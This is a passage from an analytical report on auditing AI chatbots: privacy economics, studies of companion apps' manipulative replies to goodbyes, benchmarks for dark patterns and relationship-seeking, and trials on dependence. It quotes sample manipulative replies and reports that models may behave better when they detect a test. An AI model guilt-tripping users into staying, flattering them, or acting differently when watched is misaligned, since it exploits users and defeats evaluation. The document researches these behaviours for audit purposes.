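Prices for personal data can also be low because other people have already given the information away. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) analyse this in *Too Much Data* using two people whose data are correlated. Suppose Ann and Beth are sisters, and a full profile of either is worth $10 to a company. Ann values her privacy at $5 and Beth hers at $30, perhaps because she has an illness to hide. If the company could learn about each sister only from her own data, it would buy Ann's data but not Beth's.

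Now suppose that the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.9. One sister's data then removes ρ², or 81%, of the company's uncertainty about the other. If Beth expects Ann to share, refusing protects only the remaining 19% of her privacy, so she will sell for 19% of $30, or $5.70. If Ann expects Beth to share, she will sell for 19% of $5, or $0.95.

The company pays $6.65 for two profiles worth $20 and makes $13.35. It would have made only $13.10 by buying Ann's data alone, since it would have had to pay her the full $5. The sisters lose privacy they value at $35, so they are $28.35 worse off after payment. Overall, the trade destroys $15 of value, even though both sisters agreed to it.

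If Beth valued her privacy at only $8, the trade would create $7 of value overall, but the company would gain $17.53 and the sisters would still lose $10.53. The trade destroys value overall only if the sisters together value their privacy at more than the profiles are worth to the company. The sisters' loss depends on how much each one's data reveals about the other, which researchers can estimate by predicting facts about a person from relatives' or friends' data alone.

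The sisters are in a similar position to the students who wanted money to leave TikTok on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave. Researchers could likewise ask how much money a person would accept to share her data when everyone else shares theirs, and how much she would pay for a rule that stopped everyone from sharing. A low answer to the first question doesn't show that the loss of privacy is small.

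### What would show a net loss

Users often benefit from data collection. A chatbot can give safer advice about painkillers if someone has told it about their kidney disease, and one with a memory saves people from repeating themselves. Students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to disclose sensitive details when they thought the chatbot needed them. But one student who removed personal details noticed no change in the answer. Researchers could test whether such details improve answers by submitting many real questions with and without them and having experts rate the answers blind.

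The benefit of training on users' chats is harder to measure because everyone shares it. One person's chats make no noticeable difference to the next model, so that person loses almost nothing by opting out, but the models might get worse if everybody did. Comparing people who opted out with people who didn't would miss this shared benefit.

Third-party tracking is the hardest practice to defend as a service to users. Jazlan and colleagues tested chatbots that have a private mode. With that mode on, the chatbots still answered the question but exposed neither the conversation nor the user's identity to outside companies. The remaining defence is that the data funds free access.

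That defence should be tested against a plainer version of the same chatbot, with no outside trackers, no training on chats and short data retention. Researchers could randomly assign users to the two versions for a year and compare the quality of answers, unwanted purchases and fraud. If the plainer version had to charge $1 more a month to replace lost revenue but saved users $3 a month in losses, the data collection would leave them $2 a month worse off. The extra charge might be small in practice, since ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in less than a dollar a year per weekly user in August 2026.

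## Testing how the system behaves toward users

Anyone can open an account, talk to a chatbot and record how it responds. A behavioural audit does this systematically. Suppose an investigator suspects that a companion app pressures people who try to leave. The audit has six steps:

1. Define the behaviour narrowly enough that two people reading the same reply would usually agree on whether it is there. "Manipulative" is too vague. "After the user says goodbye, the reply expresses hurt or offers a reason to stay" is much better.
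2. Write scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, and matched ones that shouldn't. If the app sounds hurt when a user merely changes the subject, goodbyes aren't the cause.
3. Simulate a user over several turns, since a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. A person can type the messages, but a language model playing the user can hold thousands of conversations.
4. Collect the replies, using a new account each time so that the app remembers nothing. Chatbots answer the same message differently on different occasions, so one try is not enough. It takes about 60 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of replies.
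5. Have people or a language model judge each reply without knowing which product wrote it.
6. Check the judge by having people label a random sample of the same replies.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp ran an audit like this on six apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers independently sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics.

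Replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five although it had earlier trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, so optimising for engagement doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot that often replies manipulatively to goodbyes.

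The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics copied from the apps, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it.

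| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
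| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if nothing had happened | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. All five tactics in the experiment kept people talking longer than a plain farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large mainly because people who got a plain farewell hardly ever replied. The most effective tactic kept people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a plain farewell. Part of this effect is unsurprising, since most people who are told there is one more thing will ask what it is.

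Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 participants, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. With the other tactics, some of the extra messages came from anger. In 250 conversations where people had replied to a manipulative goodbye, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it, including one participant who told a pleading chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

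Restraint and emotional neglect could drive customers away, and they made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The promise of one more thing did not detectably increase any of these reactions. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would therefore remove the tactics people object to and keep the one that keeps them using the app longest. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on messages, because people who say they would quit a fictional app may not quit a real one.

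The audit also doesn't establish why the apps behave this way. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, so a character may act possessively because its author described it that way. De Freitas and colleagues say that the behaviour might come from training or developers' instructions, or might be an unplanned side effect, though Flourish's results show that a company can avoid it.

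### Checking the judge

Suppose a model and a person each label the same 200 replies from an audit:

| | Person flags | Person clears |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags** | 30 | 15 |
| **Model clears** | 15 | 140 |

They agree on 170 replies, or 85%, which sounds good. But each flags only 45 replies (22.5%), so they would often agree by luck. If both flagged replies at random at that rate, both would flag 5.1% of them and both would clear 60.1%, for a chance agreement of about 65%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

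kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.57 is moderate by a common convention, and with only 200 replies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.71. The model misses a third of the replies that the person flags, and the person rejects a third of the model's flags.

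Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare behaviours. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with human labels on a standard set of test prompts. On sycophancy, which was rare, the judge Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.27.

Kappa may still not reveal that a judge is consistently too harsh. In the example above, the mistakes cancel out, so the model flags as many replies as the person does. If all 30 disagreements were instead replies that the model flagged and the person cleared, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.58, but the model would report bad behaviour in 30% of replies and the person in 15%. Investigators should therefore publish both rates alongside kappa.

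People can also miss manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios. Each scenario had a neutral reply and one that used a dark pattern, meaning a design or reply that steers people toward something they might not otherwise do. Participants said whether either reply felt manipulative. One scenario had a chatbot pushing particular products and another had a role-play with a 14-year-old turning sexual, and 31 participants noticed each of these. Only 19 noticed a reply padded to prolong the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. Asking about manipulation probably put people on their guard, so they might notice even less in ordinary use.

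In 18% of cases where participants recognised manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". An audit that relies on untrained people or users' complaints will tend to miss flattery and padding, which are probably much more common than sexual role-play with children.

### Four benchmarks

DarkBench tests for six patterns: favouring the developer's own brand, encouraging users to return by acting like a friend, sycophancy, claiming human traits, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) covers only companionship. It sorts replies by whether they encourage a bond, for instance by claiming feelings, or set a boundary, for instance by suggesting the user talk to a friend.

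HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, which Rumage (2025) describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, HumaneBench's scenarios include teenagers' worries about their bodies and pressure in unhealthy relationships. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) simulate users who gradually become attached to a chatbot.

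| Benchmark | What it tests | Who scores it | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | Replies to 660 single messages | Three models, each answering yes or no | 14 models from 2024 or earlier showed a dark pattern in 30–61% of replies, according to the strictest judge |
| INTIMA | Replies to 368 single messages | One model, rating traits low, medium or high | All four models, tested in 2025, encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries |
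| HumaneBench | 800 scenarios, each under three kinds of instruction | Three models | 10 of 15 models, tested in 2025, turned harmful when told to ignore users' interests |
| CoMPASS | Conversations of up to 12 turns | Two models, scoring from 0 to 3 | Eight models that were free to use in April 2026 averaged from 0.14 to 0.99 |

The scores are not comparable because each benchmark counts different things in different situations. DarkBench's overall average is especially hard to interpret because it gives changing the tone of a sentence the same weight as posing as a friend. The average also depends heavily on which model judges the replies. For the same replies, it was 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 43% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48% with GPT-4o. Kran and colleagues give the 48% figure as their headline result.

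In INTIMA, Gemma-3 encouraged companionship the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users declared love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they described grief or depression. INTIMA used one judge, Qwen-3. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's categories to longer conversations and uses three judges. All three chose different labels in only 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected by chance.

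HumaneBench tests each model with its default settings, with an instruction to put wellbeing first, and with an instruction to disregard wellbeing. Most models behaved acceptably by default. The third test is relevant because a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model can give it such an instruction. ForkLog reports that only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well when told to disregard wellbeing. Two of those four, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also judges, which is a reason for caution because Kran and colleagues found that Gemini was more lenient than other judges about brand bias in Gemini models.

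CoMPASS has the most informative design. Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four users, such as Ray, a 58-year-old widowed engineer, and starts with an ordinary request. Depending on the condition, the user then starts treating the chatbot as a person, grows fond of it, hands decisions over to it, or does all three. In a control condition, the user does none of these. A judge scores each of the chatbot's replies on seven signs of encouragement, where 0 means the reply sets a boundary, 1 is neutral, 2 is mildly encouraging and 3 is actively encouraging.

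Across all conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.14, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.26, GPT-5-nano 0.39, GPT-5 0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.80, Gemini 3 Flash 0.82, Grok 4.1 Fast 0.82 and an older fast version of Grok 0.99. These averages include the control conversations and the harmless early turns. When users escalated in all three ways, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models passed 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while the Claude models stayed below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7". Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, so Singh and colleagues think training after the initial text-prediction stage explains most of the differences.

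Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, and Claude models came out best, which raises the possibility of favouritism. The ranking is still fairly trustworthy, because the second judge, GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order. The size of the gaps between models is not trustworthy, because the highest average was 7.1 times the lowest in Claude's scores and only 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's. Claude gave a score of 0 to 52% of replies, and GPT-5.2 to only 9%.

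The two judges' overall scores had a correlation of 0.80, which researchers often accept as proof that a judge is reliable. Yet the judges disagreed in 10 of 24 comparisons about whether a given kind of escalation made a given model more encouraging than it was in the control condition. Correlation doesn't show whether one judge is harsher than the other. It was also high partly because the models differed so much, and it averaged only 0.47 within a single model's conversations.

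### Where audits go wrong

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. The simulated users in CoMPASS have instructions to keep escalating when the chatbot pushes back, whereas a real person might stop. Language models wrote INTIMA's test messages, using themes from 53 Reddit posts that Kaffee and colleagues selected because they described companionship in detail. Such tests can find weaknesses, but their failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. Investigators could measure the effect of simulation by running the same audit on messages donated by real users and comparing the scores.

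Most audits are also too short to catch slow effects. A friendship with a chatbot may develop over months, while twelve turns take perhaps half an hour. Singh and colleagues tried one conversation of 36 turns, and by the end the older Grok model was calling the user "my beloved". This is only one conversation, but it suggests that short tests can understate what happens later. Compressing months into twelve turns could also mislead if a model responds more cautiously to a sudden declaration of love than it would to a gradual one.

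A model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. Singh and colleagues found no sign of such detection in the models' replies, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Kran and colleagues suggest that companies use DarkBench, whose prompts are published, to train dark patterns out of their models. A model trained this way might pass DarkBench but still use dark patterns in situations the prompts don't cover. Investigators should therefore keep some scenarios secret and make them resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

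The hardest problem is that a scoring guide reflects its designers' values. DarkBench counts an attempt to foster a sense of friendship as a dark pattern, although many people download a companion app for exactly that. INTIMA classifies a reply that comforts a depressed user without mentioning professional help as setting no boundary, which Kaffee and colleagues regard as a failure to protect vulnerable people. A critic could answer that someone in distress may need comfort first, and that a reminder that they are talking to software may seem cold. CoMPASS scores ordinary empathy toward a distressed user as neutral to allow for this, but GPT-5.2 seems to have applied that allowance to every kind of reply.

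Consulting experts helps but doesn't settle such disagreements. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), another benchmark, based its rules on sessions with more than 30 psychologists and on discussions with safety staff at AI companies. Companion-app users might have written different rules. Investigators could have users and psychologists score the same replies, then report whether the ranking of products changes. Investigators could also give credit for good behaviour. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* criticises existing benchmarks for neglecting replies that help people flourish.

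### From bad behaviour to harm

An audit estimates how likely a product is to behave badly in a given situation. Harm also depends on how often users get into that situation, and on how much worse off the behaviour leaves them than they would be under the chosen baseline. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit goodbyes in about 12% of conversations on Flourish and in an earlier study of loneliness, and in 23% on an older chatbot, Cleverbot. If the rate on the five manipulative apps is 12%, and 37.4% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, then roughly 4.5% of conversations on those apps contain one.

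Someone who has five conversations a day would get about seven such replies a month. Even if each one used the most effective tactic and kept the user for the extra 82 seconds measured in the experiment, the total would be under ten minutes, which is trivial for most people. This estimate leaves out effects that build up, such as a growing sense of guilt about leaving. It also leaves out possible benefits, since a lonely user might enjoy being missed. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, so their results can't show which of these effects is larger.

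*EUDAIMONIA* does not claim that a single reply that breaks its rules harms a user. Bad behaviour in an audit is evidence of a risk of harm. A regulator can reasonably act on a serious risk before anybody has measured the harm, particularly if the behaviour does users no good and is easy to remove. The case for acting is weaker when the behaviour might also help people, as warmth toward a lonely user might. Researchers who tested 100 models found that relationship-seeking has become more common, but only studies of users can show whether it or sycophancy leaves them worse off.

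A company could run an A/B test to find out whether its system's goodbyes harm users. For three months, half its users would get plain goodbyes and the other half would get the current ones. The company would compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness and ability to stop using the system when they meant to.

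## Measuring dependence

People can rely on something without being worse off for it, as a commuter relies on a train or a diabetic on insulin. Reliance becomes dependence when people keep using a product despite enjoying it less, gaining little from it or wanting to stop. Researchers can't distinguish the two from usage records. Two women might each spend an hour every evening with the same companion app, one because she looks forward to it and the other because she can't fall asleep without it, even though the conversations now bore her.

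An investigator could ask both women how much they enjoy the app, what they get out of it and whether they have tried to use it less. It would be better still to test their behaviour by having each woman set a limit on her use for the next two weeks, then counting from the app's records how often she exceeded it. Some people exceed a limit because they have changed their minds, so the investigator should also ask each woman, the day after she exceeds hers, whether she is glad she did.

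Researchers who study AI advice can test fairly clearly for excessive reliance by checking whether people accept wrong answers. Emotional support has no wrong answers of that kind, so in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead look for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They examined 114 conversations, excluding role-play, that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found signs of such reliance in 63.2% of the conversations and evidence of harm in 10.5%. Even if every harmful conversation also contained a sign, about five in six conversations with signs would show no evidence of harm. Transcripts miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as lost sleep, but the gap is wide enough that investigators shouldn't count the signs as harm.

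### Questionnaires borrowed from addiction research

Most questionnaires on problematic chatbot use derive from the criteria psychiatrists use for addiction to drugs and gambling. Researchers adapted those criteria to video games, the internet and smartphones, and then to chatbots. The usual signs are preoccupation, distress when the product is unavailable, needing more use to get the same satisfaction, losing control over time spent, neglecting work or friends, losing interest in other activities, and using the product to escape a bad mood.

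Yu and colleagues built their Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale this way in 2024. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) shortens the scale and applies it to chatbots in general. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's AI Attachment Scale, described in the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, measures a user's bond with an AI system and leaves out most signs of addiction.

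| Questionnaire | What the items cover | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 items, including preoccupation, trouble regulating use, interference with tasks and sleep, hiding use from others, and relief of helplessness or anxiety | High scorers reported more depression and distress |
| Suh and colleagues' version | Nine of those items, plus one on becoming fully absorbed | People answered the items consistently (0.87 on a scale where 1 is the maximum) |
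| AI Attachment Scale | 15 items on emotional closeness, replacing human contact with AI, and moral regard for AI | Five studies with 1,259 participants distinguished these three components |

None of this evidence establishes that high scorers are dependent. Depressed people may use chatbots more, or may agree more readily with gloomy statements about themselves. Consistent answers show that the items are related, but the items could all be measuring enthusiasm. A more convincing validation would be to ask high and low scorers to halve their use for a month and compare how many in each group managed it.

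The two items that Suh and colleagues dropped concern irritability when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down. They reasonably left these out because a separate dependence questionnaire in the same survey covered both. But the item on failed attempts to cut down is the closest in the original scale to dependence as defined here, so anyone using the shorter version alone would miss such attempts.

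Suh and colleagues followed 114 adults and found that stronger motives of every kind for using AI predicted more problematic use a year later. What people used AI for accounted for more of this link than how often they used it, and emotional purposes mattered most. The result is plausible, but it comes partly from the wording of the scale. Someone who talks to a chatbot to manage her feelings will tend to agree that she uses it to relieve anxiety, which raises her score for problematic use. The researchers also measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem from the start.

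Questionnaires built on addiction criteria can also give high scores to people who depend on a chatbot only as a practical tool. A programmer who works with one all day may think about it often, need it more each month and become irritable when it goes down. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that such measures may confuse emotional with functional dependence. The LLM-D12 scale, which Nguyen and colleagues mention, avoids this by scoring the two separately.

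In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often defined one thing and measured another. Some papers on "dependence" defined it as addiction, others as compulsive use or excessive reliance, and a few didn't define it. The reviewers sorted the measures by content into compulsive use, emotional dependence and reliance on AI for thinking. Tests of skill are more useful than questionnaires for measuring the last of these. Almost all the studies were surveys, and more than half sampled students. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate.

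### The dispute over addiction

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction, although some researchers apply the psychiatric criteria anyway. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali argue in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* that personalised responses and emotional validation could turn support into dependence. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) think the behavioural addiction framework could help explain why intensive use seems to destabilise some vulnerable people.

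Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, reject the idea of ChatGPT addiction. Critics of the term want evidence that people have lost control of their use and are harmed by it, and heavy use alone is not evidence of either. Their objection is strong because questionnaires adapted from lists of addiction symptoms will almost always classify some people as addicted. For example, if a researcher replaces "gambling" with "dancing" in such a list, some dancers will meet the criteria.

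A 2026 review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a similar conclusion. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with these systems and that the degree of involvement varies widely. But they conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

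*Human-AI attachment* explains that, in psychology, an attachment figure comforts a person in distress and gives them the confidence to explore. The person also seeks closeness to that figure and suffers when they are separated. Someone can enjoy a chatbot's company every night without meeting all of these conditions.

The review leaves open whether chatbot addiction exists, since surveys taken at a single moment could hardly have shown that it does. Much of the disagreement is about what to call the problem. The name matters to clinics deciding whom to treat and insurers deciding what to cover, but an investigator can measure harm without settling on a name, by reporting how many people tried to stop and failed, and what they lost because of their use.

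### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in dependence wanting can persist after liking fades, as when a gambler keeps returning to a machine that no longer gives him pleasure.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether AI can separate liking from wanting. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. A relationship-seeking model joked, displayed emotion, claimed to have lived experiences, talked about itself and showed a personal interest in the user.

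The researchers controlled this behaviour by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before choosing the next word. The researchers used nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, to train another list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding it at one layer makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model more detached. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, at five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behaviour), 0.5 and 1.

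Written instructions can also make a model warm or cold, but a participant might persuade the model to abandon them. The researchers simulated this by having users ask for a change of style mid-conversation. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. As a side effect of steering, sycophancy rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trials used a narrower range of strengths. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from sycophancy.

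In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a version, a topic (their own lives or UK policy), and a model that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

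The table compares the two warm versions with the two detached ones in the main trial. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (no detectable difference) | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
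| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Not tracked weekly |

People who talked to a warm version of the model enjoyed it less as the weeks passed, but were sadder when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that liking and wanting had diverged. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model later, because the warm versions' lead in ratings was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth.

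The warm versions' falling ratings explain only about half of their shrinking lead. Those ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the detached versions rose by 0.19, so people were also getting used to a colder style. The rise in sadness doesn't necessarily show dependence. It came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people often feel sad when something they enjoy ends, such as a holiday, without being dependent on it.

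To check these reports against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Participants earned a fixed wage, so they were not paid for the extra time this took. 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points compared with 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rate of about 28% after one session. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the trials.

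The goodbye test gave a less clear result across versions. People were most likely to say goodbye to a moderately warm AI, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, and the warm and detached groups didn't differ detectably overall. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions. People can say goodbye out of affection, politeness or curiosity, so a goodbye alone is weak evidence of dependence.

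Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because an AI that gushes or claims to have had a childhood puts people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model behaved like the steered model at a strength of about 0.28. Ordinary chatbots had thus moved some way toward 0.5, the most attractive setting, without being designed as companion apps.

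Using a warm AI rather than a detached one for four weeks made no detectable difference to wellbeing. The two groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects. They don't rule out serious harm to a few people, and a month may be too short for some losses to appear. Both groups used an AI every weekday, so the trial provides little evidence about how either version compares with using no AI.

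The topic had a small effect, with people who discussed their own lives ending up 0.06 SD lower in emotional health than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their lives were about the same and those who discussed policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations displaced something more useful rather than doing direct damage. The comparison with people who had only one session was not randomised either, and the published interval for the gain from discussing policy isn't centred on the estimate, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

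### How many people showed a dependency pattern

Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each person's liking and wanting changed over the month. They sorted everyone by the direction of the two trends, with sadness at the end of the week standing for wanting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23% of people whose liking fell and wanting rose as showing signals of dependency formation. But its classification counts a tiny change the same as a large one. If everyone's trends were random noise, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four categories.

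A better benchmark uses the overall trends. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%. If the two changes were independent, 28% of participants (41% of 68%) would show the dependency pattern of falling liking and rising wanting. Only 23% did, because liking and wanting mostly moved together, so the 23% is not evidence that dependence is common.

Noise should affect the warm and detached groups about equally, so a difference between them is much better evidence. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm (NNH), which is how many people have to be exposed to something before one more of them is affected:

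NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

The number needed to harm (NNH) was 23 for warm versions compared with detached ones, a gap in risk of 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. The published odds imply that about 25% of the warm group and 21% of the detached group showed the pattern. The NNH was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. Real companion apps combine a warm AI with emotional conversations. For people who had both, compared with people who had neither, the NNH fell to 11, a gap of 9 points (roughly 27% compared with 18%).

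The figure of 11 is better supported than the figure of 23. Its 95% interval would run from about 7 to a little over 30, while the interval for 23 runs from about 12 almost to infinity, and infinity would mean no effect. The word "harm" also overstates the finding, since the people counted had a pattern of ratings and nobody established that they were worse off.

A gap of this size could arise even if wanting did not differ between the groups. Suppose wanting rises for 68% of people in both groups, but liking falls for 44% of the warm group and 38% of the detached group because the novelty of warmth wears off. The pattern would then appear in 30% and 26% of people, again a gap of about 4 points. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the warm versions did increase sadness on average. Still, the trial is better evidence that warmth affects liking and wanting differently than it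 is of how many people warmth makes dependent. To measure that share, researchers could let participants keep free access after the trial and count how many continue using an AI they say they no longer enjoy.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Researchers can't ethically make people dependent on a product and then take it away, but companies often change or withdraw products. Users don't choose when this happens, so a sudden change in their behaviour at that time is probably related to it. These disruptions are a little like deactivation experiments, but without volunteers or a randomised control group.

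Replika provided an early case in February 2023, when it removed erotic role-play without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other technology. After the update, many users felt that their companion had become someone else.

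De Freitas and his colleagues later compared that update with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each event. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed the loss of a relationship, about 20% on Replika's forum and 15% on ChatGPT's also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". People who post on these forums are probably heavier users than average, and such phrases don't establish that a poster has a mental health condition.

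The broadest study is Do, Yuan and colleagues' *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which lists 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers ran classifiers over a total of 7.1 million posts and comments, written from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for other events at the time.

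After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The last estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Changes that removed something people needed for the relationship, such as a particular model or a form of intimacy, had worse effects. The rise in the odds of expressing suicidal thoughts was 46% greater after these changes than after others. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old chats. The increase in stress faded at a rate that would erase it in about two weeks.

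These percentages describe forums, so, like average minutes of use, they can rise simply because light users leave. Suppose 1,000 people post on an ordinary day and 20 of them express suicidal thoughts. If an update merely drives away 100 casual posters, the share rises from 2% to 2.2%, an increase as large as the average effect Do and colleagues found. Do and colleagues also included most events only if users had visibly objected, so the average applies to unpopular changes, not to updates in general. Following the same accounts before and after an event would prevent departures from raising the percentage, but it would not measure the effect on people who stop posting.

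Outages would be a cleaner test of dependence, but none of the 30 events was an outage. When an app goes down for three hours, users lose access but not the companion itself, so grief would not explain their reactions. An investigator could compare people who usually chat during those hours with people who usually chat at other times. Repeated attempts to open the app and a surge of use afterwards would suggest a strong drive to return. If the affected users also slept better that night, the conversations may have been of little benefit to them.

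### Whether grief shows dependence

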